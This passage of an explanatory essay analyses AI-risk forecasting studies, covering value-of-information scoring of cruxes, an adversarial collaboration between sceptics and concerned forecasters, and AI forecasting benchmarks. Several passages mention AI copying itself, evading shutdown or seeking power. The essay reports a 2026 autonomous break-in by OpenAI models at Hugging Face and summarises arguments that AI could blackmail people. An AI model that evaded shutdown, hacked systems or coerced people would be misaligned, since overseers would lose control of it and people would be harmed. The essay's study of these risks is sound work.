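McCaslin and colleagues use the logarithmic form, which they calculate from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each possible answer, they take the divergence of the new belief from the old one, then average over the answers. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models can find good cruxes, shows that this average equals the expected fall in entropy.

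The divergence and the fall in entropy are equal only on average. If someone's estimate jumps from 5% to 60%, the divergence is large because they have learned a lot, but their entropy rises because they are less certain. A footnote in *Conditional Trees* wrongly treats the two quantities as equal after a Yes. This doesn't affect the scores, which average over both answers.

The institute also adjusts for each person's initial probability of extinction. Learning the answer to the ultimate question would remove all of a person's uncertainty, so the maximum VOI is H(p). This is about 0.025 bits for someone at 0.25% and 0.65 bits for someone at 16.8%, so the second person could learn 26 times as much. The institute divides each VOI by the person's maximum and reports the percentage. A score of 5% means the crux is expected to remove a twentieth of that person's uncertainty about extinction.

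### Two cruxes that trade places

Suppose Ivan puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and can learn the answer to one of two cruxes. Crux A is a rare event that would sharply raise his estimate if it occurred. Crux B is equally likely to double his estimate or reduce it to nearly zero.

| | Crux A | Crux B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a Yes | 2% | 50% |
| Risk after a Yes | 60% | 9.9% |
| Risk after a No | 3.9% | 0.1% |
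| Logarithmic VOI | 0.035 bits | **0.048 bits** |
| Share of the logarithmic maximum | 12% | 17% |
| Quadratic VOI | **0.0062** | 0.0024 |

The logarithmic score is the expected reduction in entropy from 0.286 bits, the entropy of Ivan's initial 5% estimate. The expected remaining entropy is 0.02 × 0.971 + 0.98 × 0.237 = 0.251 bits for crux A and 0.5 × 0.466 + 0.5 × 0.011 = 0.239 bits for crux B. The quadratic score is the expected squared change in his probability. It is 0.02 × 0.55² + 0.98 × 0.011² for crux A and 0.049² for crux B, since either answer to B moves Ivan by 4.9 percentage points.

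The measures disagree because they treat small probabilities differently. The quadratic measure depends on the change in percentage points, so a fall from 5% to 0.1% counts for little compared with a jump of 55 points. The same fall counts for much more in the logarithmic measure, which depends on ratios, because 0.1% is a fiftieth of 5%. About 70% of crux B's logarithmic score comes from the possibility of a reassuring No answer.

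Both measures describe epistemic value, which is how much Ivan's forecast should improve. Decision value is how much better his choices would be. Suppose he could buy a safeguard that is sure to prevent the catastrophe and costs a tenth as much as the catastrophe would. Buying it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%, so at 5% he doesn't. Even the bad answer to crux B would leave him at 9.9%, so crux B has no decision value for him, although the logarithmic measure ranks it first. Crux A has a 2% chance of taking him to 60%, where buying the safeguard would save him half the cost of the catastrophe on average. Crux A's decision value is therefore 0.02 × (0.6 − 0.1), or 1% of that cost.

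A threshold of 1% reverses the result. Ivan would already be paying, and resolving crux A would not change that because both answers leave the risk above 1%. Resolving crux B would lead him to stop paying half the time. A 1% threshold is plausible for a catastrophe, since about 35% of the national security professionals in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey said that society should accept a risk of less than 1%.

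In general, a crux has decision value only for people whose threshold lies between its two possible results, which are 3.9% and 60% for crux A and 0.1% and 9.9% for crux B. The quadratic measure is twice the average decision value over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. The logarithmic measure gives extra weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. Choosing between the measures therefore means guessing what risks people would act on, and for extinction the logarithmic measure's emphasis on low thresholds seems reasonable. But anyone who knows their own threshold is better off calculating the decision value directly.

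### The highest-ranked cruxes

This table shows some of the institute's results. The last two columns give VOI as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the people in each group.

| A Yes means that | Superforecasters' chance of a Yes | Effect of a Yes on their risk estimate | VOI for superforecasters | VOI for experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 6% | × 23 | 6.3% | Not asked |
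| AI locks many people out of their money, voting, travel or the internet (by 2030) | 16% | × 13 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, doubles every two years (to 2030) | 33% | × 2.5 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power (by 2050) | 38% | × 2.4 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible (by 2030) | 39% | × 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
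| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention (by 2070) | 38% | × 1.3 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI exists (by 2070) | 34% | × 0.8 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters found questions about AI doing visible harm most informative. The experts ranked two questions about alignment highest, but superforecasters thought those questions were not very informative. Fifteen of the 21 experts had also named signs related to alignment in interviews.

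The question about aligned AGI is close to a forecast of an alignment milestone. It resolves No if, by 2070, some AI system scores well on tests of general ability, programming and alignment, and surveys show that experts believe it is aligned. The six experts who answered gave this an average chance of about 54%, and the superforecasters gave it about 66%. Hardly anyone else has published a probability for such an event, but six answers are far too few to represent the field.

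However, the question also resolves Yes if nobody has built AGI. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this is why a Yes would make superforecasters slightly less worried. To separate the two possibilities, a survey would have to ask whether AGI will exist and then, assuming it does, whether it will be aligned.

VOI also ignores when a question resolves. For the experts, questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum VOI, compared with 0.6% for questions resolving by 2030 (p = .043). If AGI arrives in the 2030s, as the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 expected, an answer in 2070 will come too late to help anyone prepare. A less informative question that resolves in 2030 could be far more useful.

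### Nine times as informative

McCaslin and colleagues also tested whether their questions were more informative than those people were already forecasting. Seven or eight of the same superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

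The question about whether OpenAI will announce that it has solved superintelligence alignment scored highest of the ten popular questions, at 0.28%. This low score fits the earlier argument that the answer would be weak evidence about whether AGI will be aligned. Two others, on whether AI will generate a good film and whether a language model will beat a top chess player, scored 0.00%.

The tree questions were nine times as informative as the platform questions, but that is a very low standard because platforms don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The tree questions had also been through a selection round based partly on the same superforecasters' quick ratings, while the platform questions only had to be popular. One tree question that the institute deliberately drew from the bottom half, about AI buying goods without human involvement, scored just 0.02%. The average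 for all 75 tree questions might therefore be lower than the average for the 13 in the comparison.

The sample is an even bigger concern. The question about AI locking people out averaged 3.6% of the maximum value of information, almost entirely because of one superforecaster. This person thought the event only 0.5% likely but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The event therefore accounted for half of their total extinction risk, and the question scored 25% of the maximum for them. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. Leaving out this one answer would cut the average for the 2030 tree questions by more than a third.

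McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean because an extreme answer in a tiny sample may represent a real faction in the wider population. That's possible, but the person who gave the extreme answer here had given the same question only 1.8% in the quick round two months earlier. Across the 2030 questions, superforecasters' quick and careful ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the selection round can't have given the 2030 tree questions much of an advantage. Ratings of the later questions were much more stable overall.

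The institute found no significant difference between any two questions in either group's rankings after correcting for the number of comparisons. The study is fairly good evidence that interviewing experts can produce better cruxes than picking popular questions, but poor evidence about which crux is best. McCaslin and colleagues warn against giving the ratings much weight.

### Forecasts that don't add up

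The superforecasters' initial answers were often mutually inconsistent. Suppose someone gives extinction a 1% chance, a crux a 30% chance of resolving Yes, and extinction a 5% chance if it does. The chance of both happening is then 0.3 × 5% = 1.5%, which is higher than the 1% chance given to extinction overall. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The survey flagged such answers for revision, and the institute followed up on any that remained.

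Answers can pass this check and still misrepresent what someone believes. If the same person lowers the 5% to 3%, the joint probability becomes a possible 0.9%. But almost all the risk now falls in cases where the crux resolves Yes, and a No would have to reduce the probability of extinction to 0.14%. The main survey asked only about the effect of a Yes, and the effect of a No followed from the other answers, so this person might never notice what their answers implied. The crux would score 14% of the maximum, more than twice the average for the superforecasters' top question, even if the person thinks a No would hardly matter.

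The obvious remedy is to ask for both conditional probabilities, but their weighted average may not match the original forecast. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a forecaster who starts at 10%, thinks through one crux and gives answers that imply 13%. The paper treats this inconsistency as information because it shows that considering the crux changed the forecaster's mind.

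This is a good way to help someone think, but it distorts the measure. Imagine a crux that makes no difference, so that the forecaster says 13% whether it resolves Yes or No. Its true VOI is zero. Comparing both answers with the original 10% gives 0.0067 bits, or 1.4% of the maximum, about the same as superforecasters gave the pathogen question. The score would come entirely from the forecaster's having thought harder. It would be better to have them revise the original forecast first and then calculate VOI from consistent numbers. (Anyone who uses the sample code in that post should also know that it labels its results as bits but uses logarithms to base 10, so they are too small by a factor of 3.3.)

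Even perfectly consistent answers are only predictions of how respondents will react to news. Nobody yet knows whether a superforecaster who expects to raise an estimate a hundredfold after some event would do so. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the first questions resolve in 2030.

### Correlation and cause

The experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI took control away from people by 2030 as it would be if that didn't happen. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, because such an event might frighten governments into action and make extinction less likely.

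Seeing the event would suggest that AI is dangerous, which raises the probability of extinction, but the event might also cause a response that lowers it. A conditional forecast includes both the evidence from the event and its consequences, and the institute didn't ask interviewees to separate them.

In a more extreme example from *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026), FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than a billion dollars of damage if the US legislated a pause in training the most advanced models before the end of 2026. Its estimates were 62% with a pause, which it gave only a 1.5% chance, and 8% without. The first figure was higher because the model expected Congress to pass such a law so quickly only after some great shock, which would probably do the damage as well, not because it expected the pause to cause a disaster.

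By the institute's measure, this crux would score about 4.6% of the maximum, more than all but one of the tree questions scored with superforecasters, though they were forecasting a different outcome. That is reasonable if the aim is to watch for danger, since news of a pause would be a sign that something had gone badly wrong. But a senator who used the two numbers to decide how to vote would be making a serious mistake, because a ranking by VOI is useful for choosing which events to watch, not which to bring about or prevent.

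### AI systems as conditional forecasters

In August 2024 the institute put its best questions on public platforms. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes the question about extinction, questions about four of the indicators, and, for each indicator, a pair of questions asking for the probability of extinction if it does or doesn't happen. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between these forecasts and the study's. Platforms also suit such questions poorly, because scores give forecasters little incentive to work on forecasts for 2100, and one question in each pair will be void.

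AI systems could remove the main practical obstacle, which is labour. A tree with four questions required 16 scenarios, and one with ten would require 1,024. No superforecaster would fill in that many, but an AI system could do it with little effort. Alexander points out that this might also help with causation, because if the forecasts cover enough of the background conditions, one can compare scenarios that differ only in the event of interest.

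AI systems are already good enough at forecasting ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the AI systems were being compared with superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment employs superforecasters and so has an interest in the result, but the institute lists the same caveat. The objection matters less now that AI systems have also matched top human forecasters in the Metaculus Cup, a live contest.

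In November 2026, Alexander reported that about a year earlier the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional was. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still worse at conditionals than top superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess whether the systems were better or worse than an average smart person. The institute is working on a benchmark that should give a better answer within a few months.

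Testing causal forecasts is harder because we only see one version of history. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) get around this in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They save a game at turn 60, change one thing, and let the computer play on. Forecasters can then predict what will happen in both the original game and the altered one, and the researchers can score both predictions. In a pilot, they either changed one civilisation's government to a republic or gave that civilisation 500 gold. All nine AI models they tested made better forecasts of the altered game, on average, when told about the change.

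A check on Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. A meaningless condition left its Brier score almost unchanged, at 0.165 compared with 0.169, but telling it about the republic made the score much worse, at 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responds to the content of a condition and not just to the word "if". The result also suggests that a model can respond to a condition's content and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The researchers describe these runs as demonstrations and have not yet released the part of the benchmark that would test ordinary conditional forecasts.

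Researchers have also tested whether AI systems can write good cruxes. In a small 2023 contest described in *The promise of conditional forecasting*, people who didn't know who had written each crux rated those from a specially trained language model as more informative than those from other participants. Dai and colleagues used a stricter test that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the cruxes. They gave eight models recent news about 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and had each model propose one crux per question that would resolve within a set 30-day period. A separate AI system determined when the answer to each crux became known. The researchers then measured how far the market price of the main question moved from the day before that date to the day after.

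This avoids the problem of people mispredicting their own reactions, because it measures actual changes in belief. We see only one answer to each crux, but averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence over many cruxes still gives an unbiased estimate of their average VOI. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 bits for picking a moment at random, which scores above zero because prices are always moving. More capable models did better, but only three of the eight clearly beat the random baseline, and newer models have since overtaken those three.

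AI systems may also be poor judges of what their own forecasts depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models forecast the same event many times and looked for factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. They also asked models to name these cruxes in advance. For 15 Metaculus events and 59 basketball games, the two lists overlapped less than lists made by randomly shuffling the cruxes between them. When asked about a possible bankruptcy at Frontier Airlines, for example, a model named the company's cash reserves, but the forecasts differed in how much weight they gave a rival's recent bankruptcy. The Metaculus comparison was a harsh test because the model that named the cruxes, GPT-5.4, saw only the text of each question, while a smaller model wrote the forecasts using web searches. But the overlap was also poor for the basketball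 games, where one model did both tasks using the same scouting reports.

The institute asked experts in interviews to say in advance what would change their minds, which relies on a similar assumption about people. Nobody has run the equivalent test on the experts. One way would be to have them forecast extinction several times over a few years, record their reasons each time, and check whether their estimates moved with the cruxes they had named.

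## The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament may have changed few minds because participants never properly absorbed each other's arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive study that could test this explanation. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight weeks of collaboration barely narrowed the participants' disagreement.

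### Two groups of eleven

The institute recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) from the tournament. All had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted eleven people likely to put the risk above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

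Every participant estimated the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, partly because the organisers asked the sceptics to prepare more. The sceptics were asked to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on the subject. Rosenberg and colleagues don't describe any matching preparation for the concerned group, so the study was a better test of whether sceptics can be persuaded than of whether concerned people can be reassured.

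Every two weeks, each participant had a call, usually with a moderator, with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, and the debate continued on an online forum. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked for about an hour's work on each of four more, some of which repeated earlier questions. For each crux, participants gave the probability of a Yes and the probability of catastrophe after a Yes, and the organisers calculated the probability of catastrophe after a No.

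### How far the estimates moved

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |

Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. But three of the six gave policy as their reason, mostly because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Together the three account for 38 of the group's total fall of 55 percentage points, so the sceptics' arguments can't have caused much of the movement. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change.

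These changes are also a small test of whether people know what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but policy was the reason they gave most often when they changed their estimates.

The disagreement persisted when the question included catastrophes that some people would survive. The two groups' median probabilities of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years were 32% and 1%.

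### Value of discrimination

Value of information (VOI) concerns one person at a time. A crux can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The institute therefore also calculated value of discrimination (VOD), which is two people's disagreement now minus their expected disagreement after they learn the crux's answer. On average, the answer should bring them closer if VOD is positive and push them apart if it is negative.

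Suppose Julia puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and Karl puts it at 2%, a gap of 18 percentage points.

| | Crux A | Crux B |
|---|---|---|
| Julia's probability of a Yes | 50% | 80% |
| Karl's probability of a Yes | 50% | 5% |
| Julia's risk estimate after a Yes or a No | 30% or 10% | 24% or 4% |
| Karl's risk estimate after a Yes or a No | 3% or 1% | 21% or 1% |
| VOI for Julia, as a share of the maximum | 6% | 5% |
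| VOI for Karl, as a share of the maximum | 3% | 20% |
| Gap after a Yes or a No | 27 or 9 points | 3 or 3 points |
| **Expected gap** | **18 points** | **3 points** |

Julia learns about as much from either crux, but only crux B narrows the gap between her estimate and Karl's on average. Crux A doesn't because they agree about how likely a Yes is. Julia's two possible estimates still average 20% and Karl's still average 2%, so the gap still averages 18 points. A crux can narrow a gap on average only if the two people disagree about the chance of a Yes. Julia expects crux B to resolve Yes and Karl expects it to resolve No, and they nearly agree about what each answer would mean.

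Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale instead of in percentage points. They add up what each person would gain in logarithmic score by switching to the other's forecast if the other is right. For two probabilities a and b, this simplifies to

D(a, b) = (a − b) × log₁₀ (odds of a ÷ odds of b)

where the odds of a are a / (1 − a). Two people at 60% and 1% have a disagreement of 1.28. The value of discrimination is then

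VOD = D now − [w × D after a Yes + (1 − w) × D after a No]

The weight w is the geometric mean of the two people's odds of a Yes, converted back into a probability. For crux B, Julia's odds are 4 and Karl's are 1/19, so w is 31%. On this scale, crux B removes 93% of their disagreement, while crux A increases it by about 3%.

### The strongest cruxes

The table shows some of the results for questions resolving by 2030. The VOI columns give each group's median share of the maximum. The last column gives the median expected change in disagreement across the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

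| A Yes means that | Chance of a Yes (concerned, sceptics) | VOI for concerned | VOI for sceptics | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | −5.4% |
| Major powers declare a war that lasts at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% | −2.1% |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 15%, 2% | 0.06% | 0.00% | −1.4% |
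| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | −0.6% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 40%, 20% | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.0% |
| AI solves one of several famous problems in mathematics | 10%, 20% | 0.29% | 0.00% | +1.6% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% | +2.0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 2.43% | 0.00% | +10.3% |

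For each group, the most informative crux was whether people it already trusts will change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat such a change as a sign of important new evidence, and wouldn't simply copy their peers. If so, each group expects good evidence to persuade its own experts but pays little attention to what persuades the other group's experts.

Rosenberg and colleagues also say that the groups' other top cruxes don't overlap, but this depends on how the cruxes are ranked. They ranked the sceptics' cruxes by absolute VOI. When ranked by VOI as a share of the maximum, the question about evaluators finding dangerous abilities comes second for the sceptics and is among the top five for the concerned group.

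That question was also the best at narrowing disagreement. It names METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, but a similar group's findings would count too. For the median pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, the estimates were:

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a Yes | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% |
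| Risk after a Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk after a No | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Rosenberg and colleagues say the crux would remove 5.35% of Blake and Yael's disagreement, or 1.22 of the 22.7 percentage points between them. But the 5.35% is measured on a logarithmic scale, so it can't be applied directly to the gap in percentage points. Averaging the two possible gaps gives 21.7 points, a reduction of about one point. That reduction comes entirely from their disagreement over how likely a Yes is. If the average is weighted by Yael's own 31.5% probability of a Yes, the expected gap doesn't shrink.

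A Yes would push them further apart, to about 30 points. The crux narrows the gap on average because a No is more likely and would reassure Yael. It narrows the gap more for pairs who disagree more about the chance of a Yes. For example, Flint puts that chance at 1% and Riley at 55%, and the crux would reduce their disagreement by 23%.

Participants in the same group also interpreted the evidence differently. Ume, from the concerned group, would lower their estimate from 60% to 3% after a Yes. Ume thinks people probably won't test these abilities in a dangerous system because that would be too reckless, so a successful demonstration would most likely come from an aligned one.

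The alignment researchers' question has the opposite effect because the concerned group trusts these researchers and most of the sceptics don't. Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved theirs and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. The researchers probably won't halve their estimates, which would widen the gap between Riley and Claire.

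The question about a theoretical solution produced one of the few forecasts of an alignment milestone. It resolves Yes only if a panel chosen by the concerned group finds that most people who have thought carefully about the solution agree it should work. If that happened, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk would fall to 2%, and the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%. Both groups give a Yes a median chance of 5%, so there is little reason to expect it to narrow the gap between their estimates.

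All these figures are unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes imagining two AI disasters of increasing size, their median estimate of catastrophe after such events was 37%. When they spent about an hour on the same question, it was 17%, so they first treated the events as a reason for alarm and later as a reason for reassurance. Participants also changed their baseline estimates during the study, according to the notes to the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, so a person's figures for different cruxes don't always share the same baseline.

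### What has happened since

Most of the cruxes won't resolve until 2030, but the mathematics question seems to have an answer already. It resolves Yes if AI supplies the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and since November 2026 mathematicians have had a proof of it made with AI. A panel of researchers at the project's funder makes the formal decision.

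The sceptics had given this outcome twice the probability that the concerned group did, so their low estimates of catastrophe didn't come from a general disbelief in AI progress. The outcome also has little bearing on the main dispute, because the median estimates of catastrophe if the question resolved Yes were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, close to both groups' estimates at the end of the study.

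The OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 is relevant to two other cruxes but doesn't clearly settle either. One is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power. Autonomous hacking counts as seeking power, but the answer also depends on how the developer responded. The other crux, about dangerous abilities, requires evaluators to find that AI can make workable plans to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown under realistic conditions, and a break-in doesn't establish all of that.

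### Where the two sides part

The groups agreed that AI will become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and delays before businesses adopt new systems. Concerned participants thought human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that it wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people.

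Participants split almost evenly on whether a year of more than 15% world economic growth by 2070 would make catastrophe more or less likely. Vincent, who was concerned, put the risk at 60% with such growth and 14% without it, because AI powerful enough to produce that growth could also do great harm. Stella, also concerned, put it at 1% with the growth and 20% without it. The question excludes production by AI outside human control, so to her a Yes would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

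The groups also disagreed about how hard alignment is. Concerned participants thought nobody knows how to give an advanced system the right goals, and that many goals would give it reasons to gather resources and remove people who might interfere. Sceptics replied that only a small share of possible goals require killing everyone, that violence and deception have significant downsides, and that systems trained on human data will probably absorb human values. The median probability that AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among sceptics.

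Sceptics also had more faith in society's response. They expected people to notice dangerous behaviour early and restrict it, and gave a 20% chance that by 2100 powerful AI will exist but not be widely deployed. The concerned group put this chance at 4% and worried that competition would make companies and governments careless.

These disagreements stemmed from a difference over which outcome needs explaining. Sceptics tended to list the steps that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that must all go right for it to survive. If extinction takes four independent steps, each 50% likely, its probability is about 6%. If survival takes four such steps, the probability of extinction is about 94%. The result therefore depends on which outcome a forecaster treats as the default. Sceptics started from a world that usually changes slowly, while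 the concerned group started from what happened to many large mammals after humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that people will survive alongside something much smarter than they are.

### Longer horizons and milder disasters

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider group of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of more than half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10 in the median country. (It was 5.7 in 2020–2022.)

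| At least one bad outcome occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| No such outcome by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of a bad outcome over a thousand years for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The medians for the separate periods don't have to add up to these totals. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less about the long run, and in ratio terms they do. The concerned group's final estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Its estimate for the wider set of bad outcomes was less than five times theirs by 2100 and only a third higher over a thousand years.

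In percentage points, however, including milder disasters widened the gap between the groups' estimates of risk by 2100 from about 20 points to 27. Their totals for a thousand years are close mainly because the sceptics expect most of the danger after 2100 and the concerned group expects most of it before. For decisions this decade, that difference in timing matters more than the similar totals. The sceptics don't think AI is safe, which is probably the most useful finding here. Several called their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should prompt the same policies as a 25% chance.

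### Worldviews or missing information

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups seem to disagree fundamentally about more than AI, such as how far to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. They also say the study is strong evidence that the dispute doesn't come from failing to engage with or understand the other side. Participants clearly engaged, but how well they understood each other is less certain. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position omits that group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. The concerned group's account of the sceptics' case similarly omits the argument that 2100 is too soon, although one concerned participant called possible delays the sceptics' most interesting point.

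The choice of participants is a bigger problem. The sceptics had kept their estimates below 1% throughout the tournament, and a participant in the new study pointed out that failing to persuade people chosen for disagreeing with you is much weaker evidence than failing to persuade randomly chosen superforecasters. One of the two specialists among the sceptics replied that their lack of movement was still informative, because closer study could have exposed flaws in their earlier thinking. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show how a typical superforecaster would have reacted. With only eleven people on each side, the study also can't show how common either outlook is. The institute resampled the participants to check its rankings and found that the order of most of the sceptics' cruxes was largely noise.

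Persuasion has also been limited in adversarial collaborations on other topics. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of these scholars could test their theories by running studies together, but nobody can test a forecast of extinction by 2100 that way.

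The weakness of the short-run cruxes is poor evidence for a clash of worldviews, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. Large expected changes were therefore impossible for most sceptics, whatever the reason for their low estimates. Participants also considered each crux separately, and the institute didn't ask about combinations. Ten independent cruxes that each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement would together remove about 40%, though real cruxes overlap and would remove less.

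A shared list of questions may also miss what people disagree about. Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the study, argues in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025) that people often think with different basic concepts. One person might use a single idea of institutional competence to predict how governments will handle several crises, while another judges each crisis separately. Hickman suggests having people forecast on each other's question trees, which could reveal either a deep difference in outlook or an ordinary factual disagreement that the original questions missed.

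*Why They Disagree* (2025) offers some independent support for calling the dispute factual rather than moral. It analyses what AI's leading proponents and critics said on Lex Fridman's podcast, and finds that they differ mainly over causes and predictions. This doesn't show whether the dispute comes from general outlook or missing evidence, because either could lead people to disagree about causes.

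To show that a general outlook causes the disagreement, researchers would have to find the same split among the same people on other subjects, as commenters on the institute's summary also pointed out. If the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments only when they are about AI, it may be making an exception for a conclusion it already holds. Another commenter suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because precedent supports the opposite view. The difference in reasoning would then result from the disagreement rather than cause it.

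The study mostly tested whether exchanging arguments changes minds, and it seldom did. The study is much weaker evidence about whether new information changes minds, because the participants had little of it to share. The exception was the public and political reaction to GPT-4 during those eight weeks, which led one participant to lower their estimate from 60% to 30%, the largest single change anyone made.

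## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed the same people about AI roughly once a month since June 2025, and the institute plans to continue until 2028. The project runs long enough for new evidence to accumulate, unlike the eight-week adversarial collaboration.

The panel's 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Most of the economists and just over half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public participants had been especially engaged in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match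 the US population, but this doesn't correct for differences between people who enjoy forecasting surveys and people who don't.

Questioning the same people again shows how individuals change their minds, not just the net change that two surveys of different people would show. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, panellists estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Some participants changed their estimates much more, with 15% going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one.

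However, the 264 who answered both times are about two thirds of the panel's 399 experts and superforecasters, and the rest may have changed their minds differently. Answering questions about AI every month could also lead panellists to follow the news more closely than their colleagues do.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

Panellists usually give a range of values as well as a central estimate, so researchers can separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty. The project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports that each accounts for about half of the total variation in forecasts.

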